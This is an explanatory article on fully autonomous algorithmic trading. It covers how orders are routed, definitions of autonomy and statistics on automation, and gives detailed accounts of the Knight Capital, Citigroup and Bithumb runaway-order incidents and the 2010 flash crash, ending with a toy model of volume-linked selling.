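# Fully autonomous algorithmic trading: risks, oversight failures and the record of long-running systems

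## Trading systems that run without a human

An autonomous trading system is a program that decides on and sends orders to a financial market without a person approving each one. Banks, specialist trading firms, investment funds and private individuals use these systems to trade shares, currencies, cryptocurrencies and futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date). Some act thousands of times a second, others once a month. They avoid the delay and cost of a human decision on every trade. They also remove the chance for a person to notice a mistaken trade, and much of the supervision of automated markets is an attempt to replace that check.

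### The path of an order

Suppose that a fund with $10 million of capital runs a program that trades a share priced at about $50. The program takes in market data (current prices and recent trades) and perhaps news. From these it computes a signal, which is a numerical forecast. In this example, the forecast is that the share will rise by 20 basis points (0.2%) over the next day. The program then works out how much to hold. A common method gives each position a fixed portion of the fund's risk. If the fund accepts a gain or loss of $10,000 on this position on an ordinary day, and the share ordinarily moves by 2% a day, the program should hold $500,000 worth, or 10,000 shares.

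The program turns that target into orders. Each order names the share, the quantity, whether to buy or sell, and usually a price. Automatic checks, called pre-trade controls, can block an order before it leaves the firm, for instance because it is too large. An order that passes goes to the exchange, whose computers keep the order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell ranked by price. The exchange matches the new order against the waiting offers and reports each fill, meaning the quantity and price traded. The program then updates its record of what it holds, and the cycle starts again.

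The cost of a fill depends on the type of order and the state of the book. A market order trades immediately at the best prices available. A limit order sets the worst price the sender will accept, and any part that cannot trade at that price or better waits in the book until another trader takes it or the sender cancels it. Suppose the highest bid is $49.99, and sellers offer 300 shares at $50.01, 500 at $50.02 and 2,000 at $50.05. A market order to buy 1,000 shares takes all the shares at the two lowest prices and 200 at $50.05. The average price is $50.023, which is 4.6 basis points above the midpoint of $50.00. If selling later costs as much, the two trades together use up 9.2 of the 20 basis points in the forecast.

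An order for all 10,000 shares would do worse, since it would empty this book and then buy from whatever sellers appeared at higher prices. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and this book has too little of it. So the program sends smaller orders over an hour or a day, or posts limit orders and waits for sellers. Real programs mostly do the same. Staff of the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2019), studied 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018 and found that automated orders were almost always limit orders, and that they were smaller than manual orders and spent less time in the book.

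Many of the offers in a busy order book come from market makers, traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference. Buying at $49.99 and selling at $50.01 earns two cents a share. But market makers can lose money when their offers are out of date. If news lifts the share's value to $50.10 and a faster trader buys at $50.01 before the market maker can cancel, the market maker loses nine cents, more than four such round trips earn. Much of the profit therefore depends on latency, the delay between an event and the response to it, and a person at a keyboard is far too slow to compete. Firms shorten the delay by placing their servers in the exchange's own building, which is called colocation. Colocation accounted for a record 43.4% of cash market turnover at the National Stock Exchange of India, according to an online summary, *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026).

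Large firms run the same process with more steps. *AI in Trading* (Financial Markets Standards Board, 2026) describes an illustrative dealer that streams currency prices to clients. Its system takes in market data and the dealer's own positions, and language models condense news, central bank data and analysts' reports into signals. Other models predict prices and client interest, measure the risk of the dealer's positions and estimate what a trade will cost. Execution and pricing algorithms then determine how, where and when to trade, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The last step applies automatic limits on price, size and position. The language models are kept several steps away from execution because they are too slow to be used closer to it.

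### Four meanings of "no human intervention"

There are no people in that description, but the dealer employs staff who supervise the system. "No human intervention" can mean that nobody approves each order, that nobody watches the system as it trades, that nobody can stop it, or that nobody changes its code. Any one of these can be true of a system without the others being true.

Fast trading programs normally place orders without human approval, because a person who needed one second to read each order would hold up a system that sends hundreds in that time. Whether anyone monitors the program is a separate decision about staffing. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses a scale of autonomy, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, that is based largely on how closely a person must watch the system. Under "partial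 autonomy" the operator must monitor the system and be ready to step in immediately. Under "conditional autonomy" the operator may look away but must respond when called, and under "high autonomy" the operator may safely leave the system alone. The scale grades what a system is fit for, but an owner can also leave a program unattended when it isn't fit to run that way, and an outsider can't tell it from a highly autonomous system until something goes wrong.

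Regulated firms rarely run trading systems that nobody can stop. Australian rules, for example, require stockbrokers to have controls that can immediately suspend automated orders. The clearest exceptions are on public blockchains, where some exchanges are programs that hold a pool of two currencies and quote a price from a fixed formula. If the developers kept no administrator key, they cannot pause or change the program, although people who put money into the pool can still withdraw it.

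The operator of Tech Trader, a stock-trading system, says its code has not changed. That claim describes the system's history, and it could be true even if the owner looked at every trade. A system's behaviour can also change while its code stays the same. A program that re-estimates its forecasts from each day's prices will trade differently next year, and a supplier can replace the language model that an agent relies on. People can intervene heavily without changing the code, by adding money, withdrawing it or switching the system off for a bad week.

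The table places the main kinds of system. The entries describe usual practice, and the times are orders of magnitude.

| Kind of system | Does a person approve each order? | Does anyone watch? | Can anyone stop it? | Does anyone change the code? | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency market making | No | Yes, during trading | Yes | Yes, often | Microseconds to milliseconds |
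| Execution algorithm | No, but a person or another program sets the overall order | Usually | Yes | Yes | Milliseconds to seconds for each piece; minutes to a day for the whole |
| Systematic fund holding for days or months | Sometimes | Usually, at least daily | Yes | Usually; a few operators claim not to | Once a day to once a month |
| Language-model trading agent | Depends on the owner's settings | Depends on the owner | Yes, by cutting off its account access | The owner may; the model's supplier may too | Seconds to minutes |
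| Blockchain exchange with no administrator key | No | Anyone may | No | No | Seconds |

High-frequency market makers close most of their positions quickly. Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, measured how long large traders in US futures held their positions. For many products, the median holding period of automated traders was much less than a day, and often no more than a minute. Manual traders held their positions far longer.

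An execution algorithm only splits an order into pieces and times the trades, after a fund manager or the fund's own program has chosen what to trade and how much, such as buying 500,000 shares. One common type aims at the volume-weighted average price. It trades more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet, which keeps its average price close to the market's. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a system's level of autonomy from its scope, the range of things it may do, and note that designers often limit one to allow more of the other. Firms can let execution algorithms send thousands of orders without approval, for example, because these systems cannot select what to buy.

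Systematic funds have the wider scope, since their rules select the holdings. They hold positions for days or months, so a manager has time to read the day's list of orders before it goes out. If no one reads it, that is the fund's choice and has little to do with speed. Language-model trading agents use a large language model to read text, make decisions and call tools such as an order-sending function. They are slow by market standards, so they also leave time for approval, and an owner can choose whether to require confirmation before each trade.

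### How much trading is automated

Regulators count "algorithmic" or "automated" trading, a broad legal category, and no official figure covers autonomous trading alone. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a program determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026). The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue or process them afterwards. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, broadened the category to include trading in which people intervene, as long as a program sets any one of the parameters (Manta and Marinai, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*). It therefore includes systems that are not autonomous, such as one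 in which a trader approves every order at a price chosen by a program.

The most detailed public figures come from Haynes and Roberts, CFTC analysts who could see which orders on the Chicago exchange group CME came from automated systems. Between November 2016 and October 2018, these systems made up 84.4% of trading volume in currency futures, 73.7% in equity futures, 71.2% in interest rates, 67.6% in metals, 66.5% in energy and 55.5% in agriculture. Every share had risen from the previous two years, most steeply in metals, from 54.1%. People handled a larger share of complicated trades. In futures on the S&P 500 share index, automated systems made up 77% of the volume in single contracts but only 32% in spreads, where a trader deals in two or more related contracts at once.

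Those figures are now eight years old. In August 2025 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2025) estimated that algorithms accounted for about 85% of trading in listed Australian shares, 94% in futures on the country's main share index and 46% in futures on three-year government bonds. The Australian stockbrokers' association disputed the estimate for shares and asked what assumptions lay behind it. Its members who serve private investors thought the true share was lower, according to Financial Newswire's *Stockbrokers challenge ASIC on algorithmic trading*. But its online brokers also reported that more than 90% of their orders pass through a trading system and its filters without a broker entering them. A customer who taps "buy" on a phone has still made the decision, so estimates can vary widely depending on whether they count such orders as algorithmic.

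ESMA's estimates of high-frequency trading in European stocks depended on how it defined the practice. The narrow method counted firms whose main business is high-frequency trading, while the broad one looked at how any firm, including banks, behaved in each stock. High-frequency trading made up 24% of the value traded and 58% of orders by the narrow method, and 43% and 76% by the broad one, according to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*. The data covered 100 stocks in nine countries in May 2013, as the law firm CMS notes in *ESMA* (2014). The share of orders is much higher than the share of value because fast traders send many small orders and cancel most of them.

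CFTC staff found that automated trading rose every year from 2013 to 2018, while the volatility of end-of-day prices showed no matching trend. End-of-day prices are a weak test, though, because they don't show a crash that reverses within minutes.

### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

Most of this automation follows rules that people wrote or long-established kinds of statistical models. In February 2026, FMSB, a private body whose members are firms active in wholesale markets, published a review of how much newer forms of AI decide in trading. It found that AI usually works inside small modules of larger systems, where it forecasts a price or volume, estimates liquidity or recommends a trading venue. FMSB reported that firms were not understood to be using generative AI in direct trading. It also stated that market-facing AI is not fully autonomous, because human traders supervise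 it and can intervene.

FMSB judges autonomy here by how much humans supervise a system. It says many firms leave most of their trading decisions to automated processes, so systems it calls less than fully autonomous still send orders without human approval. The review draws on discussions with FMSB's members and does not count systems. It is therefore a good guide to what large dealers regard as normal, but a poor guide to exceptions or to markets where its members do not trade. One of its illustrative cases involves far more autonomy than it describes as typical. In that case, two dealers each deploy a reinforcement-learning agent that sets its own prices and order sizes in corporate bonds, with limited human input. FMSB accepts that such agents would be hard to test under existing rules.

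In surveys later in the year, firms reported using AI widely but delegating little to it. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February and March 2026. About 55% had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy and another 27% were running pilots, but few let it make the decisions (InvestmentNews, *Most asset managers are using AI*). *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that by late November nearly half the firms in a capital-markets survey had generative AI in production, still with limited autonomy.

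Traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that they expect to keep their work for some time because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. But they are judging their own replacements, and some of their managers are more open to automation. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, another trade press article, senior figures at DekaBank and the asset manager BNPP AM identified hedging, managing risk positions and bond markets as ready to be automated. One executive wondered whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. In the table's terms, humans on such a desk would no longer approve each order, but someone would still monitor the trading.

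Cryptocurrency markets have fewer institutional habits that hinder autonomous trading. Programs already trade on crypto exchanges, and Alex Svanevik, who heads the blockchain analytics company Nansen, predicted in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) that by 2028 people would normally trade through agents instead of clicking buttons. Many of the customers he has in mind are individuals who have no risk manager.

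## Runaway orders from faulty programs and mistaken entries

Runaway orders are unintended orders that keep going out because of a faulty program or a mistaken instruction. Regulators have documented two large cases in detail. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a faulty program. In 2022, Citigroup's London trading arm sold $1.4 billion of European shares because a trader filled in the wrong box.

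### How one error becomes a large loss

Suppose a fund's program has to buy 10,000 shares and does so 100 at a time. Traders call the full order the parent order and each piece a child order. After each purchase, the program subtracts the shares bought from the number left to buy, and it stops when that number reaches zero. If a fault breaks the subtraction, the number stays at 10,000 and the program keeps buying as long as there are sellers. A mistaken entry can do similar damage even when the program works correctly. If someone types 10 million shares instead of 10,000, the program will try to buy all 10 million.

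The unwanted purchases cost money because they push up the price. Suppose the program buys a million shares before anyone stops it, steadily raising the price from $50.00 to $52.50. The firm pays $51.25 a share on average. If the price then falls back to $50.00, the firm has lost $1.25 million and still owns the shares. Selling them pushes the price below $50.00 and adds to the loss. The total loss therefore depends on how large the position is when the orders stop and how the firm sells it.

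Firms have several chances to stop a runaway order. A pre-trade control can block it, an automatic limit can halt the program once the firm's position grows too big, and a person watching a screen can switch the program off. A loss as large as Knight's happens only when all of these fail. The human failure is often the hardest to explain afterwards, because staff could see the symptoms. At both Knight and Citigroup, staff received warnings before the first mistaken trade but did not recognise what the warnings meant.

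### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. One of its main systems for reaching the exchanges was SMARS, a router that split parent orders from other parts of the firm into child orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated what happened and set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

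In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for the Retail Liquidity Program, a service that the New York Stock Exchange planned to open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers, where a software flag (a yes-or-no marker attached to an order) could still start it. Knight's programmers reused that flag for the new function. This was safe only if Knight removed the old code from every server, because a "yes" would start Power Peg on any server that still had it.

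Power Peg had originally counted its fills and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. For the next seven years Power Peg remained on the servers and, if started, would not stop when the parent order was complete.

On 27 July Knight began installing the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

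The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails to a group of staff that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The error may have meant little even to someone who read it, since Knight had abandoned the Power Peg function nine years before.

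When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. Orders that reached the eighth started Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information did not reach SMARS.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders from small investors generated millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per parent order and about 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of single orders would have caught very little.

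Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74, so it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

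### Why Knight took 45 minutes to stop

Senior staff noticed a problem at the opening because large positions were building up in the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled parent order. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Their monitoring tool issued no automatic alerts and did not display each account's limits, so the person watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

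Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, but no automatic control enforced it. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together, or about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that average pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted in about one second. Knight automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their results breached a limit, but it had no similar control on the router that sent orders out of the firm.

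Knight also capped the limit price of a parent order at 9.5% away from the best price in the market. The cap did not apply to any of the 212 orders, because they all arrived before the opening and were bound for the opening auction.

Knight also had no procedures for such an emergency. Its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market and kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting the latest change is a common first step when an update goes wrong, but the old version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that triggered it, so those seven servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

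Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders even if no one understood the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also judged that either a simple double-check of the installation or reading the emails could have prevented the event.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend disaster drill, and on Monday morning one of its desks mistakenly kept generating quotes from that data, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by restricting the system's hours, making it stop quoting after a trade and adding an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders unchecked. The SEC criticised Knight for reacting to such events with changes that would prevent only an exact repetition.

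### What each minute cost

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, but this is only a rough measure of scale. Knight still held the positions when the orders stopped, and part of the loss came from unwinding them (selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold short). The SEC did not separate that part from the loss during the 45 minutes. The pace also varied, because the failed repair spread the fault to more servers. Stopping five minutes earlier would have saved a great deal, but not necessarily $50 million.

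The loss left Knight struggling to meet the capital requirements for brokers, and other investors had to rescue it within weeks. An early estimate, reported that month in WatersTechnology's *Order Flaw Sees Nasdaq Shut Down Single Stock*, put the loss at $440 million. In July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with another trading company, GETCO. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty on Knight, under 3% of the loss, for breaking a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under that rule.

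### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Knight's program failed to track how much of a correct order it had filled, whereas Citigroup's program worked much as its designers intended but carried out an order that was wrong. Two British regulators investigated the Citigroup case: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

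According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a client asked the London desk that morning to sell futures on a world share index. A trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk. It was a public holiday in Britain, though most European exchanges were open. A spreadsheet tool that could have built the list of shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the trade directly into the desk's order system.

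The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the total, but looked at a field that was wrong. The system normally calculated that field by multiplying the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down, so it used a default price of minus one. The screen showed minus 58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

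The order was then subject to hard blocks, which cancel an order and which the trader cannot override, and soft blocks, which only display a warning that the trader may dismiss. At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings of both kinds, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The options were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without reading to the end. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the warning about the value of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price, that warning contained no total. A final confirmation window did show a total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

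The hard blocks had removed more than half of the basket by then, and later controls removed or suspended most of the rest. The FCA's figures show how much remained at each stage.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
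| Passed to the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls once trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The controls stopped over 90% of the basket by value, but the remainder was still enormous compared with the small trade intended. The execution algorithm limited the harm because it targeted the volume-weighted average price and spread the orders over the rest of the day. After nearly 14 minutes, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. An algorithm that traded at once would have left far less time to find the mistake.

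One of the controls that suspended orders halted trading in a share when its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it during the next two years. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that the 5% setting would have stopped more.

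### Who noticed at Citigroup

The Citigroup team that normally monitored the desk's automated orders was on scheduled leave. At 08:48 it had handed its duties to a colleague on another desk, which usually handled clients' orders. Within seconds of the basket reaching the trading system, 284 alerts appeared, one for each order above $25 million. The covering desk did not pass them on. As European shares fell, it phoned other trading desks and searched news services for the cause, and answered clients' questions about the fall. It did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders until a senior manager told it, after the cancellation.

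A separate team monitored the firm for signs of disorderly trading. Its system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error almost by accident, after opening a risk screen at 09:07 to confirm that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown a long position of about $1.08 billion, but it showed a short position of $800 million that was growing rapidly. The trader went back to the order system, saw the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30. The algorithm had been trading for 14 minutes. More than ten passed before anyone looked at the right screen, and the cancellation took about three and a half more.

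An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and the fall lasted only a few minutes. The timing and quick recovery make another cause unlikely, though the FCA wrote only that the orders "coincided" with the fall. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling.

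The two fines together exceeded the trading loss, unlike at Knight. The Prudential Regulation Authority said that both it and the firm's own auditors had repeatedly warned Citigroup about weak trading controls since 2018. In August 2020 internal auditors reported that managers did not monitor when traders overrode soft blocks. That November a trader on the same desk closed a warning window and sent orders with an unintended price limit. The trader later said the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data. People who often see a warning for trivial reasons learn to click through it, so the 711 lines in May 2022 probably did not seem urgent.

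Citigroup already had a control that would have prevented the sale. Its New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. The limit was loose: by 2022 it stood at $4 billion, nearly 70 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. Citigroup added the block in London 11 days after the event.

### The two cases side by side

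| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Old code on one server no longer counted fills | A trader typed a dollar amount into the box for units |
| Missing check | An automatic stop tied to the firm's total position; a second person to check the installation | A hard block on the total value of a basket |
| First warning | Emails from 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened | A window with 711 warnings at 08:56, before any order reached an exchange |
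| Time to stop | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| Unwanted positions | About $6.65 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Loss | More than $460 million | $48 million |

The two firms built up unwanted positions at broadly similar speeds, about $150 million a minute at Knight and $100 million at Citigroup. Knight lost nearly ten times as much, partly because its orders ran for three times as long and partly because it lost about 7% of the value of its positions, against a little over 3% at Citigroup. That difference is consistent with the price moves, as Knight's trades coincided with moves of more than 10% in 37 stocks, while Citigroup sold into a broad index that fell by about 4% and soon recovered.

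Human approval did not protect Citigroup. The trader approved the mistake three times, by clicking to execute the basket, override the warnings and confirm the final total. Having already checked one number and believed it to be right, the trader had no reason to check the next screen afresh. The risk screen worked better because the trader could compare the firm's actual position with an independent expectation of what it should be. Knight's staff also had a screen of positions, but they had no such expectation for an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources.

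A program can make the same comparison. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control would not have had to check for Power Peg specifically, because a parent order for a few hundred shares should never lead to the purchase of a million.

### Other incidents at single firms

These cases are public because prices moved or regulators imposed penalties. A firm that stops a faulty program after two seconds usually has no reason to announce it, so the public record can show how runaway orders happen but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

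A year before the mistaken basket, Citigroup had a fault more like Knight's. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that in May 2021 the firm's order router began repeatedly sending orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27. By the time support staff had obtained approval and cancelled the parent order, at 14:45, the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. At 600 a second that takes about half an hour, so the loop had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

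The fault began in January 2021, when the business asked its technology team to switch off some checks in the router that another system already performed. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the router's control against duplicate orders and its checks on volume and price. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw nothing because their alerts came from the disabled control. The fault went unnoticed for about four months until a client's order exposed it, much as Power Peg had stayed dormant until a flag activated it. The exchange, rather than Citigroup, discovered the incident. The regulator's account mentions no trading loss.

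Even an order worth little money can crash a stock's price. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes an order of 11 January 2023 to sell 140,000 shares at $0.13, worth about $18,000. The broker had a control to pause any order larger than 40% of a stock's average daily volume, and this order was 384%. But the broker's code wrongly labelled one of its algorithms as internal, and the control did not apply to internal orders. The price fell to $0.0002 in less than a minute, and Nasdaq cancelled 76 trades. A dollar limit would have let the order through, since $18,000 is a small sum for a broker. The firm paid a fine of $70,000, after one of $125,000 over a similar incident in 2022.

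Warnings that traders can dismiss have remained a problem since the Citigroup case. In 2026 the exchange Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities (USA) for what it considered inadequate controls against erroneous orders between November 2021 and April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which appears to describe the same settlement, reports that the exchange also found the firm had no system for recording and reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. Citigroup's auditors had reported much the same gap in 2020.

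On 6 February 2026, an employee of Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, was paying out small cash prizes and entered the amounts in bitcoin instead of Korean won. The exchange credited 249 customers with about 620,000 bitcoins, worth some 56 trillion won (about $38 billion), according to Asiae's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. Bithumb's trading system worked normally, and customers, not a looping program, placed the orders that followed. As in the Citigroup case, a person entered a number in the wrong unit, and the system accepted a total far too large for its purpose.

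Bithumb tried to take the bitcoins back, but some customers had already sold them at market prices, The Korea Times (2026) reported the next day. The price on the exchange plunged. In June The Korea Times (2026) put Bithumb's compensation to users at about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million), a tiny fraction of the amount credited.

Bithumb had once required several people to approve such a payment. According to fnnews (2026), its chief executive told a parliamentary committee that this step had been lost during an upgrade of the exchange's operating system. Knight and Citigroup had also lost safeguards through routine software changes. Knight had moved the function that counted fills, and Citigroup had switched off duplicate checks.

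South Korean regulators then inspected the country's five main cryptocurrency exchanges. In April the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reported that three of them checked only once every 24 hours whether customers' recorded balances matched the coins the exchange held. The exchanges also lacked adequate kill switches, which halt transactions at once when the two figures diverge. The commission decided to require a comparison every five minutes and an automatic halt if the gap is large. It also decided to require a program that blocks any payment whose unit or quantity differs from the plan, and a second person to check any payment an employee enters by hand.

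## How trading programs amplify a price fall into a flash crash

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in price followed by a quick recovery. In the best-known case, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by about 9% within minutes (Lee, Cheng and Koh, 2011, *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*). The programs involved largely worked as designed, and the crash came from how they reacted to one another. Investigators did not trace it to a faulty program like Knight Capital's or a mistaken entry like Citigroup's.

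### Rules that turn a price fall into more selling

A fall in price usually attracts buyers, and their purchases slow the fall. In a crash, the fall triggers more sales or drives buyers away, and several common kinds of trading program can cause this.

Some execution algorithms sell a fixed percentage of recent trading volume. Their designers assume that heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers, which is roughly true on an ordinary day. In a panic, volume can rise because many traders are trying to sell the same asset. The algorithm then sells faster just as buyers become scarce.

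Market makers limit how much they hold, because a large holding could ruin them if the price kept falling. Suppose ten market makers will each hold at most 2,000 shares. A fund wants to sell 100,000 shares, and no one else will buy at the current price. The ten reach their limits after 20,000 shares and withdraw their bids, or lower them until someone else wants to buy. Before then, a market maker at its limit may sell to another that still has room, which adds to the trading volume but doesn't increase the 20,000 shares the group can hold.

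Stop-loss orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. An investor who paid $50 for a share might choose $45. When the price reaches that level, the stop-loss usually becomes a market order. If many investors have chosen $45, the first sales may push the price to $44.50 and trigger the stop-loss orders set at that price.

Leverage, or holding a position larger than one's own capital, has a similar effect. A lender or exchange sells the position when the trader's collateral runs low, even if the trader wants to keep it.

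### The sale of 75,000 futures on 6 May 2010

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written by CFTC and SEC staff and released on 30 September 2010. It traces the crash to E-mini futures, contracts on the S&P 500 share index that trade on the Chicago exchange CME. Markets were already unusually volatile that day, and liquidity was thinning. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

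The report did not name the seller, which was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The company said in May that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market.

The group used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale of this size, according to the staff report, the group had combined manual trading with algorithms that also took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

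The first buyers included fast traders, other intermediaries and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold shares, or units of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. The fast traders soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another, which the staff report compares to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

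By 2:45:28 the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The price had fallen more than 5% in about four and a half minutes.

By then the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,600 a minute. If it was keeping to 9% of trading volume, total volume was about 29,000 contracts a minute, compared with an average of about 5,900 over the previous three days. At that average volume, the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed well over two hours to finish.

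An automatic check at CME then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The check pauses trading when stop-loss orders are about to trigger one another and the resulting trades would move the price by more than 6 index points, about 0.6% at the time. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new opening price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

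The pause let new bids collect without sellers immediately using them up. Five seconds is too short for most people to study a market, so many of these bids probably came from programs or from traders already watching their screens. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped the recovery, though a single event isn't enough to prove that it did. According to the staff report, the large seller's algorithm kept going until about 2:51, so it sold the remaining 40,000 contracts while the price was rising.

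### A toy model of selling tied to volume

A toy model shows how an algorithm of this kind can speed itself up. It is a deliberate simplification and does not estimate what happened in 2010. Let V0 be the number of contracts that would trade each minute without the seller. Let k be the number of times each contract the algorithm sells is passed on within the minute, counting the algorithm's own sale as the first. The algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so:

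volume this minute = V0 + k × 0.09 × volume last minute

Suppose V0 is 10,000 and k is 5. In the first minute the algorithm sells 900 contracts, which change hands five times and add 4,500 to the volume. The total is now 14,500, so the algorithm next sells 1,305. That raises the volume to 16,525, and the algorithm sells 1,487. The increases shrink each minute, and volume settles where one minute's figure equals the next:

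V = V0 / (1 − 0.09k)

This gives about 18,200 contracts a minute, of which the algorithm sells about 1,640 instead of the original 900.

| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Volume per minute once settled | Algorithm's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 5 | 18,200 | 1,640 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

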